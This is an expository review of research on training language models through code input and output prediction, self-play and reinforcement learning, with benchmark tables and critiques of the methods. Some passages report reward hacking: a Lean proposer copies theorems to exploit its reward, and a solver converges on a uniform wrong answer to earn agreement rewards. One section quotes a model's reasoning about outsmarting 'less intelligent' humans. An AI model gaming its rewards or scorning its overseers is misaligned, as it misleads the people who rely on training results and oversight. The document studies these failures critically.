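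The method relies on gradients. The loss on a solution measures how badly the model predicts it, and the gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for the correct answer to a proposed task, and g_ref the average gradient for the 32 mathematics solutions. A small training step of size η on the proposed task lowers the loss on the mathematics solutions by approximately

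η × (g · g_ref).

This dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, but also when g is simply long. To reward only the direction, *CompassPlay* uses the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖).

The reward is 1 if training on the coding task would move the parameters in exactly the direction that helps with the mathematics solutions, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The system recalculates both gradients as the model changes.

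The researchers trained the 7B Coder model for 200 steps. The ± figures are standard deviations across three runs:

| Training | Three coding tests | Five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| AZR's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The gain of 1.5 points over AZR's reward on coding is large compared with the variation between runs. Three runs are too few to be confident in the gain of 2.65 points on mathematics, where the results varied more. Two of the three coding tests are the halves of CRUXEval, which resemble the training tasks.

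Calculating gradients also takes time. A full run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 with AZR's reward. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. *CompassPlay* relies on 32 human-written problems to steer the proposer towards mathematics, so the mathematics tests are closer to its training than to AZR's.

A more direct approach, used by an earlier method called SOAR, is to train a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks and see whether it improves. *CompassPlay* tested its own version of SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours to run only 20 steps and ended with a mathematics average of 33.2%, below the untrained model. Because this version differed from the original in five ways, the result is better evidence of how much compute the method needs than of how well it works.

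They also tried their own reward on theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the proposer learned to exploit it by copying. The reference was the proof of a theorem shown to the proposer, and a copy of that theorem has a similar gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new statement differed from the original cut this to below 0.5%. The corrected method used 40% fewer GPU-hours to solve as many theorems as a difficulty reward had solved after 150 iterations. By iteration 150, however, the two methods had solved nearly the same number, 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems.

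### When the loop breaks down

Self-play can also make a model worse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on output-prediction tasks that it wrote itself, and compared the effects of the rewards with those of the validity filter. Some versions rewarded the solver for matching the executor's output, while others rewarded it for agreement among its own attempts. For example, if 12 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those 12 earned a reward of 0.75, whether or not the answer was right.

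| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the executor | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Agreeing with itself | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

The untrained model scored about 14%. With the filter, even a reward that ignored the correct answer led to large gains, but every version collapsed without the filter.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned full marks. This collapse was faster when the proposer's reward depended on the executor's output. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote clearer tasks, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. When the solver was instead rewarded for matching the executor, training collapsed because the buffer filled with programs whose outputs varied from run to run, making the stored answers useless.

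They conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. Their second experiment qualifies this conclusion, using a tiny language with 15 operators in which every valid program returns a single whole number, the same one on every run. Without the filter, versions that rewarded agreement still fell from about 53% to 38% or lower, while versions that rewarded correct answers stayed near their starting level. Rewarding correct answers can therefore prevent a collapse if the language rules out ambiguous tasks, which Python does not.

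Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let in some invalid programs, with rewards based on the model's own answers. Letting in 20% of the invalid programs lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.4% to 65.1%, but letting in 40% lowered it to 0.4%. In another run, they used a perfect filter for 150 steps and then let in 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run with a perfect filter throughout. This is puzzling because letting in 5% from the start had done almost no harm, and it suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

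Even with a perfect filter, the model learned quickly for only about 160 steps, while it was adding new tasks. It then learned more slowly as it reused old ones, and stopped improving after about step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the tasks it proposed entered the training pool.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that any closed loop will eventually stall like this, because it keeps reworking what the model already contains. They tried to measure how much a model could learn from AZR-style tasks. They took the model's loss on each token when it first appeared in training, subtracted the loss on the same token after training, and summed the differences. Text adds much to this total only if it contains patterns that the model can learn. Trivial text adds almost nothing because the model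 predicts it well from the start, and random text adds little because the model never learns to predict it.

Over repeated rounds of self-play, this total rose and fell instead of growing steadily. Liu and colleagues recommend bringing in outside information and enlarging the model as training proceeds. Their experiments were small, and they acknowledge that researchers have not yet widely tested the measure and that learnable patterns are not always useful. The gains from *GASP*'s contest problems and *CompassPlay*'s mathematics solutions are consistent with their argument, but AZR gained nothing lasting from starting with LeetCode problems. Outside material may help more if it guides training throughout than if it is used only at the start.

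### An alarming chain of thought

During the Llama 3.1 8B run, Zhao and colleagues noticed several worrying passages in the model's reasoning. They print one from step 132, which they call the "uh-oh moment". It contains the model's plan for a new task, which calls for a ridiculously convoluted function and states that the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent ...".

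The model's instructions explain part of this. The prompt describes the task as an IQ test for a "test subject" and asks for a program whose output is hard to predict, and the reward favours tasks that the solver often fails. Trying to outsmart the solver is therefore close to what the proposer is supposed to do. But the remark about less intelligent humans has no basis in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such passages appeared, or whether the untrained Llama model writes similar things given the same prompt, so it is unclear whether self-play caused them.

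They acknowledge that they did not address how to manage a self-improving system safely. In their view, people still need to oversee the training even when they no longer write the tasks, and they call for more research on how to do this.

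## What skills does each direction train?

Researchers usually expect the two directions to teach different skills. A model predicting an output has to track the variables as the program changes them, while a model predicting an input has to propose a candidate, test it and backtrack if the test fails. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe output prediction as step-by-step logical reasoning and compare input prediction to trial and error. Li and colleagues hope that training on both will also teach planning, searching through possible states and splitting a problem into parts.

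Gu and colleagues instead see input prediction as a test of whether a model understands what a function does as a whole. Such understanding can replace searching, as in one of their functions, which repeatedly copies an item of a list onto the end of the same list, so that a list of n numbers grows to 2n − 1. The model has to find an input that produces [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. It could try one list after another, or it could notice that the function only adds to the end, so the output must begin with the input. Since the output has nine numbers, the input must be the first five, [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. GPT-4 incorrectly answered [2, 6, 1], which would have produced only five numbers. Because either method can find the input, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model searched or understood the function.

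### Is "abduction" the right word?

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce regarded abduction as a process of inquiry alongside deduction and induction. The word now usually means finding the best explanation. For example, a doctor who sees a fever and a cough will think of flu before a rare tropical disease. But input prediction accepts any input that works, and nothing makes one working input more plausible than another, so "inverting a function" would be a more accurate name for it than "abduction".

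Zhao, Ji and colleagues ask for the simplest input, but only one input works in their example. The function returns a list followed by the same number of extra items, so the input has to be the first half of the output. They check predicted inputs by running the program, which doesn't distinguish simple inputs from elaborate ones.

Input prediction is loosely called abduction, which makes it risky to compare studies. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, paired experiments that used the same model and method on different kinds of reasoning. Median accuracy was 42.5% on abduction and 80.0% on deduction. Scores on code show no such consistent gap between input prediction and output prediction, so the survey's figures are weak evidence about input prediction.

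In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on worked answers to one kind of puzzle at a time, then tested them on detective stories, logic problems and other tasks in ordinary language. Training on "deduction" helped most and training on "abduction" helped least, although the best averages for Qwen3-8B were close, at 70.1% and 69.3%. These results don't show that output prediction transfers better than input prediction, because the "deduction" training was much closer to input prediction. Its puzzles ask for truth values that make a logical formula true. Written as a program, the formula is the function, True is the output, and the truth values are the missing input.

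The puzzles came from *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025), which hides a hypothesis, a rule or an observation, much as the code tasks hide one member of a triple. Its abduction puzzles are designed to be hard to solve forwards and efficient to solve backwards, whereas programs are often easier to work through forwards.

### How hard is it to run a program backwards?

A model can predict an output in about as many steps as the program takes. Finding an input can take far more. This function adds up the weights that its input selects:

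```python
def g(keep):
    weights = [3, 5, 8, 13]
    return sum(w for w, k in zip(weights, keep) if k)
```

The input is a list of four True or False values, one for each weight. A model given the input only has to add up a few numbers, but a model given the output 16 has to find a set of weights with that total. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, and two of them work: 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8. Trying all 16 sets is easy, but each extra weight doubles the number of sets, and 40 weights give more than a trillion. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast for every list of large weights.

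The same difficulty arises for programs in general. If every program finishes quickly and every input has a limited length, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed input produces a given output, but finding such an input is NP-hard. A fast method for finding inputs would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is NP-hard because any logical formula can be written as a program that takes values for the formula's variables and returns True when the formula holds. Finding an input that returns True then means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

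In training, at least one input always works, because the executor produced the output by running the code on one. Finding one can still be hard. If a fast method always found an input when one existed, we could also use it to decide whether one exists, by running it for its guaranteed time and checking whether its answer works.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many individual programs are easy to invert. Cryptographers, however, design hash functions to be hard to invert in almost every case. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. A computer can do this almost instantly, but finding a text that gives a chosen result by guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and nobody knows a practical method that is much better. A model asked to find such a text would fail every time and learn nothing from the task.

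### Why short functions are often easier to invert

The weights problem is hard because the program fixes the weights. If they were part of the input, the model could solve the problem by choosing a single weight of 16. Short test functions often allow easy answers like this. For example, the even-number function accepts [10].

In another example from Gu and colleagues, a function removes any "a"s from the end of a text and then any "e"s. GPT-4 predicted that "xxxxaaee" would become "xxxx". The first step removes nothing because the text ends in "e", so the correct output is "xxxxaa". But when GPT-4 had to find an input that gives "xxxxaa", it correctly answered "xxxxaae". Adding an "e" to the output was enough to find this input.

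The scores on CRUXEval don't show that either direction is always harder. Tang and colleagues report 66.0% on inputs and 61.0% on outputs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and 83.4% and 78.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested four other models from 2024 with chain of thought:

| Model | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.6 | 82.8 |
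| Qwen-max | 75.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1 | 40.3 |

Three of the four models predicted outputs better than inputs, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes when stepping through a program. Llama's low output score may be due more to the prompt than to the model, since Tang and colleagues measured 63.7% for the older Llama 3 70B. So which direction looks harder depends on the model and the test conditions as well as the functions.

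### What happens when a model practises one direction?

If the directions teach different skills, models trained on only one of them should improve on different tests. Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on only the input questions or only the output questions from CodeI/O, about 1.75 million of each. They also trained it on a mix of 1.59 million questions of both kinds. These are the average over all 14 tests and some of the individual scores:

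| Test | No extra stage | Inputs only | Outputs only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 54.8 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| KorBench (invented rules) | 38.7 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 42.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | 10.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| CRUXEval-I | 61.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
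| CRUXEval-O | 60.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 65.9 |

The averages differ by at most 0.6 points, and the choice of test questions alone shifts each average by about a third of a point. These differences are no reason to prefer one direction over the other, and only a slight reason to prefer the mix.

Scores differ more on the individual tests, but most of these tests have few questions. The 3.6-point gap on GPQA is 16 of its 448 questions, and a score on a test of that size has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 2.2-point gap on KorBench could also be due to chance. The best evidence of a real difference comes from BBH, which has about 6,500 questions. Output training leads there and also on the Chinese version, where it scores 72.1% to input training's 69.4%. Some BBH tasks require tracking a changing situation, such as who holds which object after a series of swaps, but others involve sarcasm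 or film recommendations. The overall score doesn't show which kind improved.

On ZebraLogic, the input-prediction and output-prediction versions scored the same, half a point above the model without the extra stage. This benchmark should be a good test of the search hypothesis, because its puzzles require finding an arrangement that fits a set of clues, such as clues about who lives in which house. If input prediction taught a general ability to search, it should have helped more here than output prediction did.

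The two CRUXEval rows suggest that the two directions train overlapping skills. Training on inputs alone raised the output score by 4.5 points and the input score by only 1.5. Some of this may come from extra training of any kind, since Li and colleagues' six runs with other datasets averaged 59.7% on inputs and 61.3% on outputs. Compared with those averages, input training scored about 3 points higher in both directions, while output training scored 4.3 points higher on outputs and 1.4 points higher on inputs. A likely reason is that testing a candidate input requires working out its output, so practice on inputs includes practice on outputs, whereas predicting an output rarely involves searching for an input.

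Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with self-play, using the general Qwen2.5 7B model:

| Tasks in training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Outputs | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Outputs and inputs | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Outputs, inputs and program induction | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

They conclude that each kind of task contributes in a distinct and essential way. This is plausible for program induction, which added 3.0 points. Input prediction added only 0.5 points, combining a small loss on code with a gain of 1.3 points on mathematics. Two of the six mathematics tests have 30 problems each, and solving one more of these problems raises the mathematics average by 0.56 points, so solving two or three more could account for the whole gain.

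They also didn't train a model on input prediction alone. It might have done as well as the output-only model, in which case the two kinds of practice would be largely interchangeable, or it might have done much worse. They trained each version only once, and a repeat could easily reverse a half-point difference.

### Longer answers on input tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also noticed that their models approached the two tasks differently. On output tasks, a model went through the code and wrote down intermediate results, while on input tasks it tried one input after another until the result matched. In the earlier example with running totals, the model found an answer on its fifth attempt.

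Answers grew longer during training on all three kinds of task, and by far the most on input prediction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute this to trial and error, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If following the program takes T steps and each guessed input works with probability q, a model that guesses and checks needs an average of 1/q guesses, or T/q steps. With q = 1/5, the answer is about five times as long as for the corresponding output prediction task.

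But longer answers don't show that the model is getting better at searching. A model that learned to choose better candidates would need fewer of them, so its answers would get shorter. Longer answers could simply mean that the model has learned to keep trying after its first candidate fails, which is useful but a more modest skill than choosing good candidates. To distinguish the two, researchers could count how many candidates a model tries on a fixed set of tasks before and after training.

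### Testing the directions through prompts

Zhao, Ji and colleagues compared input and output prediction without training a model. The model describes step by step what it thinks the function does, then uses this description to make a prediction. An interpreter checks the prediction, and the model can then revise its description and try again. If input prediction depends on understanding a function as a whole, the description should improve input prediction more than output prediction.

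| CRUXEval score | Chain of thought | Description only | Description and one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, inputs | 71.0 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o, outputs | 89.1 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inputs | 73.6 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outputs | 82.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 |

For these two models, the description helped with predicting inputs and hurt with predicting outputs. A summary of what a function is for may distract a model from the exact steps, which are all it needs to predict an output. But for Qwen-max and Llama 3.1 70B, the description lowered both scores. On 102 problems from LiveCodeBench, it lowered seven of the eight scores across the four models. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the chain-of-thought prompts included two worked examples and the other prompts had none.

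Revision helped GPT-4o about equally in both directions, reducing its errors by 29% on inputs and 30% on outputs. Its input score rose more, by 6.6 points compared with 4.0 for outputs, but it also had more wrong inputs to correct. The search hypothesis would predict that feedback matters more for inputs, and the similar error reductions don't show that.

The study also included four sets of program-induction problems. With one revision, GPT-4o solved between 11% and 41% of them, depending on the set. These problems differed from those used in the other two tasks, so the low scores don't show that induction is harder in itself. The study didn't train any of the models, so its results concern what the tasks require of a model, not what it learns from practising them.

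### One skill or two?

Gu and colleagues found that models that were good at input prediction were generally good at output prediction too. This could mean that both rely on the same skill, or it could reflect the tendency of larger and better-trained models to do better at most things. Across individual problems, however, they found little or no correlation between how hard a function was for input prediction and how hard it was for output prediction.

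GPT-4's complete failures in the two directions overlap more than chance would predict. With chain of thought and ten attempts at each task, it never predicted the right output for 54 of the 800 functions and never found a correct input for 65. Twenty-two functions were in both groups, whereas about four would be expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Some functions are evidently confusing in both directions, although most of GPT-4's complete failures were in only one.

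An early fine-tuning experiment by Gu and colleagues gives the clearest sign of separate learning. They trained Code Llama 34B on test lines written in one of two orders. For the even-number function, these would be:

```python
assert f([3, 4, 6]) == 10
assert 10 == f([3, 4, 6])
```

The two lines mean the same thing, but a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the first line trains it to predict the output and the second trains it to predict the input. On input prediction, the model trained on the first order scored almost 10 points lower than the one trained on the second, though still higher than the untrained model. Gu and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that "B is A".

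The model in that experiment answered without any reasoning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models reasoned first, and training on inputs and training on outputs led to scores only 1.7 points apart on CRUXEval-I. The models and data were different, so the comparison is rough, but written reasoning would plausibly narrow the gap because a model can use the same forward steps in both tasks. The two skills remain partly separate even with reasoning. When Tang and colleagues added step rewards for outputs alone, output prediction improved and input prediction got worse.

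There is fair evidence that models need some practice in each direction, and that practice in one partly carries over to the other. The evidence is weak for the stronger hypothesis that output prediction builds a general ability to track state and input prediction builds a general ability to search. It consists mostly of differences of a point or two between single runs, and practice at input prediction showed no benefit on logic-grid puzzles, where better search should have helped.

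*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used a better design for this question, with controlled reinforcement learning on four kinds of logical reasoning. Deduction and abduction were one of the most closely linked pairs, which fits the overlap seen with code. But on problems outside the range covered in training, deduction kept roughly 50% to 70% of its gains, while performance on abduction fell below its level before the reinforcement learning. The drop was statistically significant for six of the ten training mixes tested. If input prediction behaves the same way, practice on short, easily inverted functions would do little for longer ones. The study used logical tasks instead of programs, though, and researchers use the word "abduction" loosely, so only a similar experiment on code could show whether input prediction does the same.

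## Do the gains carry over to mathematics, logic and writing code?

Researchers make three separate claims about training on input and output prediction. The first is that it makes models better at predicting what code does. This is well established. *CodeReasoner* and *ExecVerify* each raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of this skill by 18 to 20 points.

Results are more mixed for the claim that this training also improves models at mathematics, logic puzzles or writing programs. CodeI/O added one or two points on tests unlike its training data, and ExecVerify helped a little with writing code. Absolute Zero led to large gains in mathematics, though they were much smaller for Llama models than for Qwen models.

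Better scores in mathematics don't establish the boldest claim, that training gives a model new abilities. The model may only have learned to put its answer in the place the checker reads, or to rely more often on a method it could already use.

### Six kinds of reasoning compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 training problems in six domains: mathematics, code writing, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation", their name for input and output prediction.

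The simulation problems came from the Python-Edu part of CodeI/O. Keeping one input-output pair per program left 227,000 examples, from which the researchers drew about 12,100 at random. They had a weaker and a stronger Qwen model each attempt every problem 16 times. They were left with 3,700 problems after dropping those that the weaker model solved at least 15 times, those that the stronger model never solved, and those that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one.

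To measure transfer, researchers took 3,000 problems from each of six domains and trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 32B by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Another run used all 18,000 problems. They evaluated each model on 13 benchmarks covering the six domains.

Scores in mathematics, code writing and science rose readily after training in other domains, but those in logic, tables and code prediction rose mainly after training on the same kind of problem. The 32B model showed a similar pattern, with slightly more transfer to tables. In both models, the easier tests gained most from outside training, while hard ones such as AIME (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench gained little. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out.

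Cheng and colleagues describe this pattern for outside training in general and do not single out code prediction. It suggests that practising code prediction can help with mathematics, science and code writing but does little for logic puzzles or tables. It is not evidence that code prediction transfers especially well. The size of the effect is also hard to judge because their heatmap scales the colours separately for each test. A warm colour means a training set did well compared with the others on that test, even if all the gains were small.

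Training on the mixture of all six domains generally matched or beat training on a single domain, so adding code prediction to other data seems to do little harm. Selecting harder problems had a clearer downside. When the researchers trained the 7B model on mathematics problems filtered to be harder, it scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for unfiltered problems, but 73.1% on HumanEval, compared with 82.3%. These are single runs, but choosing hard tasks, as *ExecVerify* does for code prediction, may improve the trained skill and reduce transfer.

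### A problem with Guru's input tasks

Guru rewards a code prediction only if it exactly matches the stored answer. This works for output prediction, but for input prediction it rejects every correct answer that differs from the stored one, and training then makes those answers less likely.

The difficulty filter probably skewed the selection of input tasks further. If a task has many valid inputs, even a strong model will rarely pick the stored one, so it will appear to fail every time and the filter will remove the task. The remaining input tasks are likely to be ones with only one natural answer. Guru therefore gives little evidence about whether input prediction transfers when answers are properly checked.

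It also weakens the finding that code prediction needs its own training data. The only code-prediction test among the 13 used 200 questions from CodeI/O. On that test, the final 32B model trained on all of Guru scored 12.6%, below the 7B model's 15.6%, even though the larger model was far better on CRUXEval. Strict matching of inputs in the test would help explain why both scores were so low and why the larger model scored lower.

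The final models give these results on CRUXEval, alongside models trained mainly on mathematics:

| Model | CRUXEval-I | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|
| Guru-7B | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Guru-32B | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 71.1 | 82.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | 72.6 | 67.8 |

At 7B, Guru was better than Open-Reasoner-Zero at predicting outputs but worse at predicting inputs. Rewarding only the stored input could have caused this by teaching the model to look for that input rather than any that works. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Guru-32B did better on both. Code prediction also made up only 4% of Guru's training problems, so the other 96% could account for much of the difference.

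### Predicting outputs without seeing the program

*Teaching LLM to Reason* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TeaR, a method that trains models to predict outputs without seeing the code. The model is given a description of a programming problem and a specific input, and has to work out the answer. For the even-number function, the question would be "What is the sum of the even numbers in [3, 4, 6]?" The executor still supplies the correct answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

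The code was hidden for two reasons. First, on a sample of easy LeetCode problems, two Qwen models wrote correct programs about 20 percentage points more often than they worked out the answers to small test cases. This suggested that a model can learn to write a solution without being able to carry it out. Second, programs are often designed for large inputs, which makes them needlessly long to follow on small ones. In one problem, which involved adding to parts of a list and finding the largest value in a range, following the efficient program took 695 tokens of reasoning, while a more direct approach took 236.

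The researchers started from LeetCode problems and removed those that were easy to guess, including any with eight or fewer possible answers. They also dropped test cases that took over a second to run or had an input or output longer than 200 characters. This left 200,000 examples from 2,400 problems.

These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The last column is Alibaba's own Instruct version, which it tuned for general use:

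| Test | Untrained | TeaR | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 56.0 | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | 9.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 61.0 | 72.6 | 80.5 |
| CRUXEval | 46.5 | 59.8 | 52.8 |

The trained model scores much higher than the starting model, but the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so its scores understate its ability. The Instruct version did about as well as the trained model on MATH and much better on BBH and HumanEval. Bao and colleagues used the MATH test to choose which saved version of their model to keep, which probably inflates its MATH score slightly.

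Results on individual BBH tasks suggest that some of the improvement was very general. Practice at following a process should help a model track objects as people swap them, and accuracy on that task rose from 76.0% to 88.8%. But accuracy at recommending films rose even more, from 69.6% to 85.6%. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign of broad reasoning ability. It could also mean that the model got better at answering questions in the expected form.

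A fairer comparison started from the same model and used the same kind of reinforcement learning on different data. The scores are averages for each group of tests:

| Training data | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 82.5 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
| Output prediction with the program shown | 82.4 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Output prediction from the description (TeaR) | 83.1 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

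On mathematics and code, the three kinds of training gave nearly the same results, as one would expect if general benefits such as better formatting explain most of the gain. On logic, however, TeaR led mathematics training by 3.5 points. Both models had the same chance to learn good formatting, so this lead is better evidence of transfer than the large gains over the untrained model, though it comes from one run of each.

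The lead disappeared when the prompt included the program and told the model to follow it. Li and colleagues found that CodeI/O worked almost as well without the programs. Both results are evidence against the idea that the gains in reasoning come from following code line by line. Working through a well-defined problem with a checkable answer may matter more.

TeaR also helped models that could already reason at length, which makes better formatting a less likely explanation for the gains. On three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the average score over 11 tests rose by 1.4 points for the 1.5B model, 3.1 for the 7B model and 2.0 for the 32B model. The 7B model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 23.3% to 30.5%.

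The researchers also trained the same 7B model by rewarding it for writing programs that solved the problems. Its logic average rose from 42.6% to 44.3%, compared with 48.2% for TeaR. The results table shows its score on code tests falling from 52.5% to 43.5%, but the text describes almost no gain, so the 43.5% may be a misprint.

### Would random rewards have worked too?

A surprising experiment casts doubt on many reported gains in mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some of them useless. Its starting score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, was 49.4%. These were the gains:

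| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards given at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They generally didn't help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made those models worse. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with useless rewards, although random rewards worked less reliably on the smaller ones. Guru, TeaR and most of the Absolute Zero experiments used Qwen2.5 models, so a rise in those models' mathematics scores could have little to do with predicting code.

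Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its mathematics answers and works out the result without running the code, which is a form of output prediction. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share to around 90% or more, even with useless rewards. Prompts that encouraged the model to use code also raised its score.

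Training on code prediction could have the same effect by making a Qwen model use code more often when it does mathematics. The gain would be real, but it would come from a tendency the model already had, and a model without that tendency might gain nothing.

### Why random rewards can help

Researchers disagree about how a random reward can improve anything. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit in each direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 could fall only to 0.72 before clipping takes effect, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases. Random rewards encourage both equally often, so over time the model does more of what it already tended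 to do, which raises its score if its usual approach is a good one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions instead. They gave three models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B 21.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. None of the three could do this for a set of problems released after the Qwen models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily when trained with correct rewards, but not with random ones.

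They also found a simpler reason to distrust some gains. Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt uses the official chat format, which the models had not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it gets without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

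Leaked questions don't fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards also helped on data its researchers believe the model had not seen, and disputes that clipping is the cause. The researchers argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo rather than Qwen. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. Both versions learned from the same answers and random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version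 gained 13.7. When the earlier version had written them, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively. Since the training was identical, the difference in gains must come from what each version could already do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. Prompts for code prediction also ask for reasoning and a final answer in a fixed form, so part of the benefit of training on them could come from repeating that request thousands of times.

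*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause of the gains unresolved. For code prediction, the most direct test would be to train the same model on the same tasks with random rewards and measure how much of the gain in mathematics remains. The closest result so far comes from *ASTOR*, where training on writing commit messages gave more than three quarters of the gain in output prediction.

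The gains on Llama are less exposed to this problem, but they were small for both Absolute Zero and CodeI/O. CodeI/O trained its models by imitation rather than with rewards, so random-reward effects can't explain its gains, although other side effects of extra training might.

### New skills from combining old ones

Even if the gains are real, the training may only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Chae and colleagues found that the advantage of Absolute Zero models disappeared when the untrained models had enough attempts at each problem. The results for Guru were mixed. On AIME, the untrained 7B model caught up with Guru-7B at 64 attempts, but the untrained 32B model never caught up with Guru-32B. On logic-grid puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the untrained ones could not. Those puzzles were part of Guru's training data, so this is evidence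 that the models learned the task, but not that the gains carry over to other tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also tracked the 7B model on code prediction during training. In the first 160 steps, its first-attempt accuracy rose while its chance of success over many attempts fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. The researchers caution that such comparisons depend on sampling settings, since more random sampling gives the trained model more varied attempts.

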